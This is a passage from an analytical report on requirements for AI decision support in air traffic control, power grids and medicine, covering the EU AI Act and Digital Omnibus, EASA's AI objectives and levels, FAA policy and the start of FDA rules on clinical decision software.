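An earlier European project, AISA, built a system that combined a knowledge graph with expert rules and machine learning. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022) describe a preliminary study that compared the system's awareness with that of real controllers in simulations. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates European air traffic research, the two were comparable, but much work remained to integrate them. This gives some support for using knowledge graphs, but it does not show that language models add anything.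 It also exposes a gap in the argument that an aid needs awareness of its own, because the user may not benefit from that awareness. The AI in the formaldehyde plant also made projections, yet its users did worse on the question about projection.

Hildebrandt leaves several of the requirements open, despite the column of yeses:

- Self-monitoring is the hardest. To check whether confidence is justified, the system needs the right answers, which are available in a simulator but hard to establish in live operations. It also has to recognise situations that it knows nothing about.
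- Operator state modelling is easier in a simulator, which provides rich data on what controllers do. Real control rooms may need biometric sensors.
- Coherence becomes difficult when agents work for different organisations, for example when one follows separation standards and another an airline's fuel policy.
- Governed activation can be no better than the confidence estimates it uses.

Agents built on the same model may also agree because they make the same mistake. Hildebrandt suggests that safety-critical systems may need different models to check one another, which would add cost and perhaps delay.

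### A longer list, for design teams

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) starts from the people who will use the system. Kirwan works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and drew 165 requirements from seven decades of human-factors research and from existing rules. EASA guidance also includes 51 of them. The requirements cover machine-learning assistants but not large language models, which Kirwan believed EU law ruled out for safety-critical use.

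| Area | Requirements | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users take part in the analysis of hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Can the person reject a task that the AI assigns? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the user see which data the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | Does the user know the limits of the AI's language skills? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? |
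| Errors and failure management | 13 | Can the user check critical functions on displays that bypass the AI? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | Will simulator exercises show what AI failure looks like? |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Will staff keep their just-culture protections? |

The published counts add up to 167. The requirements are written as questions, which design teams answer with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, giving a reason. In a preprint of the same work, Kirwan explains that the questions are meant to help designers, not to certify a product, and that the field is so new that nobody is yet sure of the best answer to many of them.

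Kirwan went through the questions with the teams behind three prototypes from HAIKU, an EU research project, usually in a one-day session for each:

- FOCUS helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock such as a lightning strike. It detects the startle from signals such as heart rate, tracks the pilot's eyes and highlights the instrument that needs attention.
- COMBI suggests up to three alternative airports when a flight cannot land as planned. It takes less than a minute, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for a crew.
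- ISA proposes the order of landings and take-offs at an airport with one runway.

The FOCUS session raised 27 issues for the designers to consider. It led to changes or further work in areas including spoken directions, how the display shows that the AI is on, and possible interference with other cockpit alerts. The teams found the process useful, but Kirwan did not compare them with teams that had designed without the questions. We can therefore conclude that the questions can prompt improvements, but not how much safer they make a product.

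Some of the yes answers are generous. The teams answered yes on whether people can detect the AI's errors because pilots noticed when something was wrong, but we can't tell from this whether they missed other errors. The pilots and controllers did not trust the tools too much, but they knew they were testing prototypes, and nobody had taught them how to recognise a malfunction. They may become less careful after a year of good advice from the tools.

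The teams also judged that the human stays in charge in all three cases. But ISA implements its new sequence automatically if the controller does nothing for a short time, so a controller who is too busy to notice the proposal accepts it by default. Hildebrandt's rules would not allow this, because they require the controller to confirm even at the highest level of intervention.

### What architecture cannot supply

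Kirwan asks whether staff will need new licences, how they will keep their skills and whether they will practise handling wrong advice from the aid. Other questions concern staff numbers, pay and legal liability. Liability is awkward for a controller because, after an accident, a court may ask why they failed to recognise bad advice or why they rejected good advice. A complete audit trail can show which of these happened, but the employer and the law determine the consequences for the controller.

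These areas are also the least tested part of the list. Many of their questions could not be answered yet for FOCUS because its design was too undeveloped. A more mature airport safety tool prompted discussion of staffing and training. Pilots and controllers who tried the three prototypes said they would want specialised training before using such systems.

### Where the lists agree, and how to check them

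Both authors want the user to be able to see the AI's picture of the situation. They also both call for forecasts, reasons, logs, signs of uncertainty and clear limits on the AI's authority. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out several of the same requirements for power grids, railways and air traffic, including auditability and continuous monitoring of the AI. This agreement is some evidence that the lists are sensible, though all three draw on much of the same research, including Endsley's.

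Hildebrandt and Kirwan differ most over what should happen when the AI is wrong. Hildebrandt relies on the system to detect its own problems and warn the user. Kirwan also asks for displays that do not pass through the AI, so that the controller can still check its advice against raw radar data if self-monitoring fails. Given how hard self-monitoring is, independent displays look essential. Kirwan also asks whether people know what the system records about them, which matters for operator modelling because pilots may worry that data on their heart rate or stress could be used to judge them medically unfit to fly.

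Inspectors can check a good deal without a trial. Tukaric (2022) used an existing framework to rate the awareness of the AISA system and find parts that needed improvement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared their framework with GridOptions, a tool already in use in a grid control room. They found that it offers operators several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, but still needs to quantify uncertainty and reliability. Such checks can find a missing function, but they cannot establish that an existing one helps the user:

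| Requirement | What inspection can show | What only a trial can show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and temporal depth | Which data feeds and records exist | Whether they stay accurate and current in heavy traffic |
| Comprehension and projection | Which rules and forecasts the system uses | Whether forecasts are right, and whether controllers can still make their own |
| Transparency | Whether the screen shows reasons and the age of the data | Whether a busy controller notices and understands them |
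| Operator state modelling | Which signals the system records | Whether its estimate matches the controller's real workload and awareness |
| Auditability | Whether logs link each output to its data and rules | Whether investigators can reconstruct an incident from them |
| Governed activation | Whether the rules are explicit and limit the AI's authority | Whether alerts come at the right time and with the right urgency |
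| Coherence and self-monitoring | Whether the checks exist | Whether they catch deliberate faults and contradictions |
| Training | Whether the course includes wrong advice | Whether trained staff catch it |

Engineers can run some of these trials, such as those that measure forecast accuracy, on recorded traffic without a controller. Trials of awareness, workload or the use of advice need real operators. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months rather than days, because the way people work with an AI system may change as they get used to it.

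## What does the EU AI Act require across sectors, and from when?

The lists by Hildebrandt and Kirwan are voluntary, but the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes a shorter set of compulsory requirements on AI systems that it classifies as "high-risk". It divides the duties between the company that develops the system and puts it on the market (the provider) and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a grid company (the deployer). The most important duties for decision support are in Articles 13, 14 and 26.

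None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in the last week of July the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

### Two routes to "high-risk"

One way an AI system can be high-risk under the Act is through the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment and cars. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the system must itself be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. This usually means that an independent "notified body" checks the product before it goes on sale.

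For products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, providers and deployers must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Those requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars, trains and ships, so the Commission has to bring them into each sector's own rules.

A system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The entry that matters most for control rooms covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task, but must document the reasons. According to the European Commission, requiring a person to be involved is not enough on its own to qualify for this exemption.

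Some dangerous work is not clearly covered by either route. Annex III does not mention chemical production, so the advice system in the simulated formaldehyde plant would not be a listed use. It could be high-risk only as a safety component of regulated equipment. The Commission's example for pressure equipment is a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, whereas the formaldehyde plant's system only gives advice.

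### What providers and deployers must do

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear and complete instructions. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight. Together these details come close to a written operational design domain. The requirement for explainability is weaker, because the instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Instructions cannot supply live information, such as the age of the radar data, so the display has to show it.

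Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood after the Omnibus, lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
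- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. For a system that only gives advice, the ability to disregard its output matters more than the stop button, because a recommended turn has no effect until an air traffic controller acts on it.

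Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if it appears to present a risk, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before introducing the system. A hospital that made radiologists ask a manager before rejecting the AI's reading would struggle to show that it had given them the necessary authority.

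The law therefore includes transparency and oversight but largely omits situation awareness. Article 14 covers people's understanding of the AI system, without explicitly addressing whether they still understand the traffic, the patient or the plant.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026, and they entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), listed uses must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments did not change Articles 13, 14 or 26.

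If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model by those dates, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An image reader first sold in July 2028 could therefore still be sold to private clinics years later without having to satisfy Article 14. How long such exemptions last will depend largely on whether retraining a system counts as a significant change, which the Omnibus does not settle.

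The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as set by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify. However, a further clause covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by marketing a conflict adviser as a fuel-saving tool if its errors could lead to a collision.

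Under the new wording, when a person must approve a decision-support system's advice, the provider can argue that bad advice endangers nobody unless that person also fails to catch it. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that people do catch bad advice.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, the lighter regime. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, but the Omnibus does not include Article 26 among the provisions to carry over.

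The "AI literacy" duty, which already applies, is now weaker. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter duty in Article 26 to train overseers remains, but it covers only high-risk systems and applies only from the new dates.

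### Classifying three tools

| Step | Image reader in a hospital | Conflict-resolution adviser for controllers | Congestion adviser for a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a law in Annex I cover it? | Yes, the medical device rules (Section A) | Doubtful | No |
| Is it a regulated product or a safety component? | A product in its own right | A safety component | Disputable |
| Does it need third-party assessment? | Normally yes | Depends on aviation law | Not relevant to this route |
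| Is it a listed use in Annex III? | Usually no | No | Only if it is a safety component and the grid company is a "critical entity" |
| Do Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply directly? | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | No | Uncertain; if so, from 2 December 2027 |

The hospital tool is the clearest case because software that helps a radiologist find disease is itself a medical device, so nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component. Software that informs a diagnosis also normally needs a notified body's approval under the medical device rules.

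The date is less certain if the image reader also decides which emergency patients to treat first. Annex III lists such triage systems separately, so the tool could be high-risk by both routes. The provider would then follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the Omnibus, read literally, would apply the earlier date of December 2027.

The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where the Section A laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties need not apply in full. Providers of medical AI can therefore be fairly sure that their product is high-risk, but they do not yet know exactly what the Act will require of them.

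The conflict-resolution adviser helps keep aircraft apart, so it is a safety component in the ordinary sense. Its legal status is still unclear because Annex I refers to the EU's main aviation safety regulation only as far as it concerns drones, and Annex III lists road traffic but not air traffic. This makes little practical difference, since Articles 13, 14 and 26 would not apply directly to a Section B product anyway. The requirements affect air traffic control through Article 108, which obliges the Commission to take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA is doing the preparatory work for those rules.

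Less of the Act reaches aviation through this indirect path. The Omnibus extended the obligation to more parts of aviation law, but the obligation covers only the section of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, so the employer's duty to give overseers training and authority must come from aviation's own rules. The obligation is also looser than the one for machinery, where the new rules must "reflect" the Act's requirements and meet a deadline. For aviation, the Commission only has to take those requirements into account, and it has no deadline.

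### Why the grid adviser is the hardest case

A congestion adviser such as GridOptions warns when power flows will overload a line and recommends how to reroute them. It is not a regulated product, so whether it is high-risk depends on Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions for high-risk status from the Commission's draft guidelines. The tool must be a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of the listed infrastructure, and the company using it must be a designated critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a smaller one that lacks this designation.

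For the safety-component condition, the draft guidelines require the tool to protect the infrastructure directly. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* point both ways:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, to "enrich the decision-making process" |
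| | Warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads |
| | Forecasts grid imbalances, even though a malfunction could affect grid stability |

The first two descriptions could fit the same product. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk rules would describe its congestion adviser as one source of information among several, but a regulator could answer that the tool supports decisions on load distribution.

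The European Commission's reasoning about the outage warning is also weak. It argues that a wrong warning would not create an outage, but this addresses only false alarms. The tool may also fail to predict an outage, and an operator who has come to rely on its warnings may then miss it too. In the same draft, the Commission's guidance on regulated products counts false negatives among the failures that can make a system a safety component.

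If the final guidelines keep the present examples, many AI systems that advise grid operators will probably fall outside Articles 13, 14 and 26 because a person decides whether to act on the advice. However, the Commission's general rule is that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk. Regulators could also argue that the new clause on systems whose failure would endanger health and safety covers these systems, because blackouts can cause deaths.

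### The standards are late

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on a single standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

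One official reason for the Omnibus was the late arrival of standards, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the AI Act, which the preamble cites as a threat to the original timetable. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a company satisfy the AI Act and its sector's product law together. The dates in the final law are fixed, unlike those in the Commission's original proposal, so they will not move again automatically if the standards are still not ready.

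In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) has issued a guideline on Article 14, and the Commission is preparing guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither gives a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

### Abilities without a test

Critics object that Article 14 lists abilities without explaining how to show that a person has them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective", when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limitations well enough. Research on other laws suggests that human oversight requirements are particularly hard to turn into tests.

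The Act's wording supports this objection. Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning in the training material might appear to do that. But a radiologist can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong reading. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance, but it does not specify a trial with real users and deliberately wrong advice. A provider could therefore have plenty of test data on its model but no estimate of *c*, the share of the model's errors that users catch.

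The usual reply is that a law for all sectors cannot set such tests, and that standards and sector rules will. This has some merit, because an air traffic controller may have under a minute to reject a bad suggested turn, while a radiologist can look at a scan again, so the same pass mark would not suit both. Standards could still prescribe a common method, such as inserting known errors into realistic work and counting how many of them people catch, and let each sector set its own pass mark. A standard that required only a warning label, an override button and a training record would be easier to audit but would not answer the critics' question.

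The reply is most convincing in aviation and medicine, where regulators already examine products before use and can demand such trials. It is least convincing for the grid adviser, because the test in a standard for high-risk systems will not bind the tool's provider if the Commission decides that the tool is not a safety component.

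## What must an AI system show before use in aviation, and has any shown it?

EASA has written a detailed list of what an AI system should show before use in aviation, but the list is still guidance. The US regulator, the FAA, agrees with each manufacturer individually on what evidence is needed.

The main European text is Concept Paper Issue 2 of March 2024, in which EASA sets out numbered objectives for machine-learning systems. The objectives that apply to a system depend partly on its authority, meaning its ability to make decisions without needing the user's approval.

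### Levels of authority

The last column of this table applies EASA's scale to the two converging airliners.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not applicable | Sorts recorded radar tracks |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Predicts that the aircraft will pass 3 miles apart |
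| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Full | Recommends a 15-degree turn |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the user can check and override everything | Full | Transmits the turn once the controller accepts it |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial | Handles some of the aircraft and discusses plans with the controller |
| 3A | Runs the operation, while the user steps in after an alert | Limited | Controls the sector under a remote supervisor |
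| 3B | Runs the operation with no user | None | Controls the sector alone |

Issue 2 starts at Level 1. Level 0 appears in a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026.

A system's level does not change during operation. It is based on the system's most capable function, even if users rarely switch that function on. Developers who are unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

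That rule matters for a tool that carries out its proposal with one click. Issue 2 places automatic execution at Level 2A even when the user makes the decision, but a note in the same chapter allows some automatic execution at Level 1, so a cautious developer would classify such a tool as 2A. ISA, the runway tool that implements its sequence if the controller does nothing, would be at least 2A under these definitions.

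### What each step up adds

EASA considers existing guidance on interface design sufficient for Level 1A. Level 1B also requires explanations, because the user needs them to judge the advice. Level 2A adds objectives on how the person and the system communicate and recover from errors and failures. At Level 2B, the system must also be able to share its assessment of the situation, give reasons for a plan and redistribute tasks.

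Existing guidance is more useful for AI in the cockpit than in air traffic management. Large aeroplanes must already meet CS 25.1302, a specification that aims to prevent crew errors through good design and to help crews manage the errors that still occur. For air traffic management, EASA found no existing requirements covering the whole field to which it could add human-factors requirements for AI, so it refers developers to assessment methods from SESAR and EUROCONTROL.

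A separate scale describes how much harm a failure could do. For aircraft, design assurance levels run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The two scales are largely independent, so even a Level 1A display can be safety-critical.

EASA will at first accept machine learning in aircraft components only at assurance level C or below. For ground software, it excludes the top two of four assurance levels, and its table matches the second of those to level C. The limit is therefore tighter for air traffic controllers' tools than for pilots' tools.

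### Explanations: how much, when and whether they are true

In its explainability objectives, which carry the prefix EXP, EASA asks for explanations that let the user assess whether the advice is appropriate. It suggests they could include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, the trade-offs it made, its data sources and the assumptions behind its training. For the recommended turn, the controller might see that the tool's goal is to minimise extra distance, that it has ruled out a descent because of traffic below, and that its wind data come from a forecast.

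Under objective EXP-13, developers should match the level of detail in explanations to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and someone in a hurry needs less. Where the system allows it, users should be able to adjust the level of detail themselves (EXP-14).

EASA's advice about trust is questionable. The agency reasons that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation than those who don't. A developer who followed this advice would give the least information to the people most prone to automation bias, who may need more encouragement to check the system's output.

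EXP-15 requires developers to decide when each explanation appears, and EXP-16 lets the user ask for more. The user should get the information before any action that will affect the operation. For example, EASA says a system that can lower the undercarriage should tell the crew before doing so, because the aircraft will then fly differently. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, so those can come later.

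When pilots and controllers are under too much pressure to follow a long explanation, they have to rely on what they learned in training about how the system usually reasons. EASA calls this "latent explainability". It is a sensible approach, but it assumes that the system is behaving as usual, so the training would help least when the system makes an unusual error.

EASA's objective EXP-17 is a single sentence requiring developers to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA describes possible methods for meeting most of the other explainability objectives in this group, but none for this one. The omission is serious for systems that write fluent text, because their explanations can be clear but invalid.

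### Warnings outside the tested conditions

Three objectives require the system to check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain (EXP-05), that its outputs stay within the expected performance limits (EXP-06) and that its confidence is high enough (EXP-07).

EASA asks for the input check to cover both range and distribution. A range check would detect an aircraft flying higher than any in the training data, but not a combination of ordinary values that rarely or never occurred together in that data, such as a common altitude, a common speed and a strong wind from an unusual direction. A distribution check can catch some of these combinations.

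EXP-19 requires the system to report unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to respond, and EXP-18 requires training in how to respond. For example, if the conflict adviser reports that a thunderstorm has taken it outside its domain, the controller needs to know whether to ignore only its recommended turns or its conflict predictions as well.

The system must also record data for investigators. They should be able to use the recordings to reconstruct its inputs, outputs and exchanges with the user, and to find when communication between the system and the user got worse. In airborne systems, the memory must survive a crash.

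### Shared awareness, cross-checks and diagnosis

The human-factors objectives (prefixed HF) come closest to requiring situation awareness. The examples show how the first six might apply in a control room.

| Objective | The system must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation | Combines radar tracks, clearances and signs of the controller's workload |
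| HF-02 | Reinforce the user's situation awareness | Points out a third aircraft drifting off its heading |
| HF-03 | Support shared situation awareness | Shows what it expects each aircraft to do and accepts corrections |
| HF-04 | Request a cross-check when procedures require one | Asks for approval before it sends a clearance |
| HF-05 | In complex normal situations, notice a poor strategy, argue for a better one and handle a refusal | Suggests a descent when the controller keeps adding turns |
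| HF-06 | In complex abnormal situations, report the problem, its root cause, a solution and the consequences, and respond to the user's arguments | Reports that a failed transmitter is stopping its messages from reaching aircraft |

EASA presents this group as applying to Level 2B. The cross-check in HF-04 is a partial exception, because the accompanying guidance also expects Level 2A systems to let users check or veto each decision.

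A tool that only recommends a turn is at Level 1B, so these objectives would not require it to support the controller's situation awareness. This is probably because users with full authority still have to think the problem through. Results from the simulated formaldehyde plant, where the AI only gave advice, give some reason to doubt this. The objectives therefore leave out many of the systems whose users might lose awareness while formally in charge.

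HF-02 and HF-03 also create a risk that an error could pass unnoticed from the AI to the user, or from the user to the AI. EASA expects users to consult the AI to improve their own picture of the situation, since it can monitor more data than they can. EASA also wants the AI to change its picture when the user asks. Kirwan's independent displays would reduce the risk.

None of these six objectives sets a pass mark, such as the share of wrong recommendations that users must catch. A separate objective requires that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". A trial could measure how often people accept bad advice, but it could not show that there is no risk of over-reliance.

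### Which texts are binding

EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. It can still affect a real project, because EASA can refer to the objectives when it sets the conditions for approving a particular product. The other texts are at different stages:

| Text | Date | Status | Main scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance | Levels 1 and 2, machine learning that stays fixed after approval |
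| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal | Detailed specifications for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| Paper to Asia-Pacific authorities | September 2026 | Information for other regulators | Summary of EASA's approach |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Future proposal | Applies the framework to each area of aviation |

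EASA's summary of Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation only through the sector's own rules. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will build the framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. Until then, the first proposal would have limited reach even if adopted. The recent work that EASA listed in September 2026 did not include the second proposal.

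The first proposal also leaves out generative AI, reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems, which EASA intends to add later. Hildebrandt's design combines language models with a knowledge graph, so both parts are outside the proposal's scope.

Proposed Issue 03 fills some of these gaps, though only as draft guidance. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and described it as the last concept paper under its current AI plan. The draft's Level 3 material covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

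In its September paper, which imposes no duties, EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough for oversight, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A controller who has anchored on the tool's recommendation would not meet that condition.

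### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) starts from existing aircraft rules, which require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training. "Learning" AI, which continues to change during operation, remains a research topic and may need new rules.

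Where existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on new ones in an issue paper, which records how a particular project will show compliance. This was still the approach in March 2026, when the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) called for coordination with the agency's policy staff on any design using AI and said an issue paper might be necessary. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft, and apply what it learns to more critical ones.

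EASA and the FAA differ most sharply over whether AI can be a teammate. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot, shares goals and renegotiates who does what. The FAA says in its roadmap that AI "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The FAA worries that human-like language blurs responsibility and leads pilots to expect human-like mistakes. It wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with the system, whereas under EASA's objectives HF-05 and HF-06, the system should exchange arguments with its user.

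EASA shares part of this concern and uses the term "situation representation" for the machine to avoid personifying it, although its guidance on HF-03 refers to the system's own "situation awareness". Because of this dispute, a manufacturer could design a conversational assistant to meet EASA's objectives and then have to describe and justify it quite differently in the United States.

The FAA also treats most problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors issues, unless AI introduces a new risk. This avoids duplicating decades of cockpit rules, but the roadmap therefore has no counterpart to EASA's detailed objectives on explanations and shared awareness, and manufacturers know less in advance about what the FAA will ask for.

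### A joint standard for machine learning

Manufacturers would prefer to produce one set of evidence for both regulators. The European aviation standards body EUROCAE and its American partner, SAE International, are writing a joint standard for this purpose, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The standard addresses a problem with applying conventional software assurance to neural networks. Engineers conventionally trace each requirement to particular lines of code and then check that their tests have run all of the code. A neural network has no lines that correspond to individual requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise the whole network, so full coverage is almost no evidence of the network's quality.

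The draft replaces this tracing with "learning assurance", which checks the process that produced the model. Developers first define what the model must do, select and check the data, train the model and test it on separate data. They then install it in the aircraft's hardware and software and show that it still performs as it did after training. The second stage matters because the equipment on board has much less computing capacity than the computers used for training.

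According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is mainly concerned that the draft will arrive too late to support the agency's rulemaking, and wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic equipment. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants manufacturers to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, including its expected error, its confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the operational design domain.

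The FAA's objection is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a poor model. But tests of the finished model cannot include every situation that will arise in use. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and a manufacturer seeking approval in the United States and Europe will probably need both.

EASA was right to worry about timing. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for more critical systems. A separate report on human factors is also still a draft.

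### The black-box objection

A common objection to neural networks in aviation is that people should not have to depend on a system nobody can explain. The FAA roadmap accepts much of the premise. Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every part of a system, but the thousands of numerical weights in a network may mean nothing to a human reviewer. Engineers also struggle to list the ways a network could fail, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

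According to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, the industry has replied that regulators should judge a function by what it does and how it affects safety, regardless of how engineers built it. On this view, pilots care whether the equipment works and whether it alerts them when it fails.

This is a good answer for functions with limited consequences and conditions that engineers can test thoroughly. It is weaker for critical functions because it depends on the system detecting its own failures, one of the hardest of Hildebrandt's requirements. In response, EASA is keeping machine learning out of the most critical components for now, and requires an extra layer of protection where explainability and learning assurance leave too much risk. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ended in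 September 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

Judging a system by its behaviour is also not enough for its users. A regulator may be satisfied that a conflict adviser is right often enough, but a controller still has to decide whether the particular turn it suggests is safe, and the adviser's reasons matter to that decision.

### What regulators have approved

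The clearest case is a function from Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial. The function is at design assurance level D, and would be at Level 1B on EASA's scale because the pilot decides whether to change altitude.

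The FAA approved an issue paper for this function that sets out how Collins can show that the network meets the existing rules. This approval does not itself authorize installing the product or using it in flight, but it shows that a manufacturer and a regulator can agree on how to certify a simple neural network.

In Europe, several manufacturers have applied to EASA under project-specific conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved product and describes assistance to pilots and controllers as something the industry is exploring.

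Two other systems provide only limited evidence that AI has met the requirements for use in aviation. The FAA roadmap reports that the latest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses risk models developed through machine learning. This is an important precedent for using machine learning in design, but publishing a standard is different from approving a particular product. SMART, the FAA's congestion tool, is in live use, but it helps manage traffic flow on the ground, and the roadmap is mainly about aircraft. The HAIKU aids that pilots and controllers have tried are still prototypes.

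So far, as the Collins submission shows, it has been enough to describe the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no trial of whether pilots notice a bad recommendation. Going without such a trial is defensible for a function whose failure would have only minor effects. A conflict adviser would need more evidence, because its safety depends on how often controllers catch its mistakes.

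## What must clinical AI show before use, and what evidence stands behind it?

Hospitals already use a great deal of machine learning, whereas aviation regulators have approved hardly any so far. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Other programs advise American doctors without FDA review, because US law does not count them as devices. A developer therefore first has to work out whether its product counts as a device.

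### Four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
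3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
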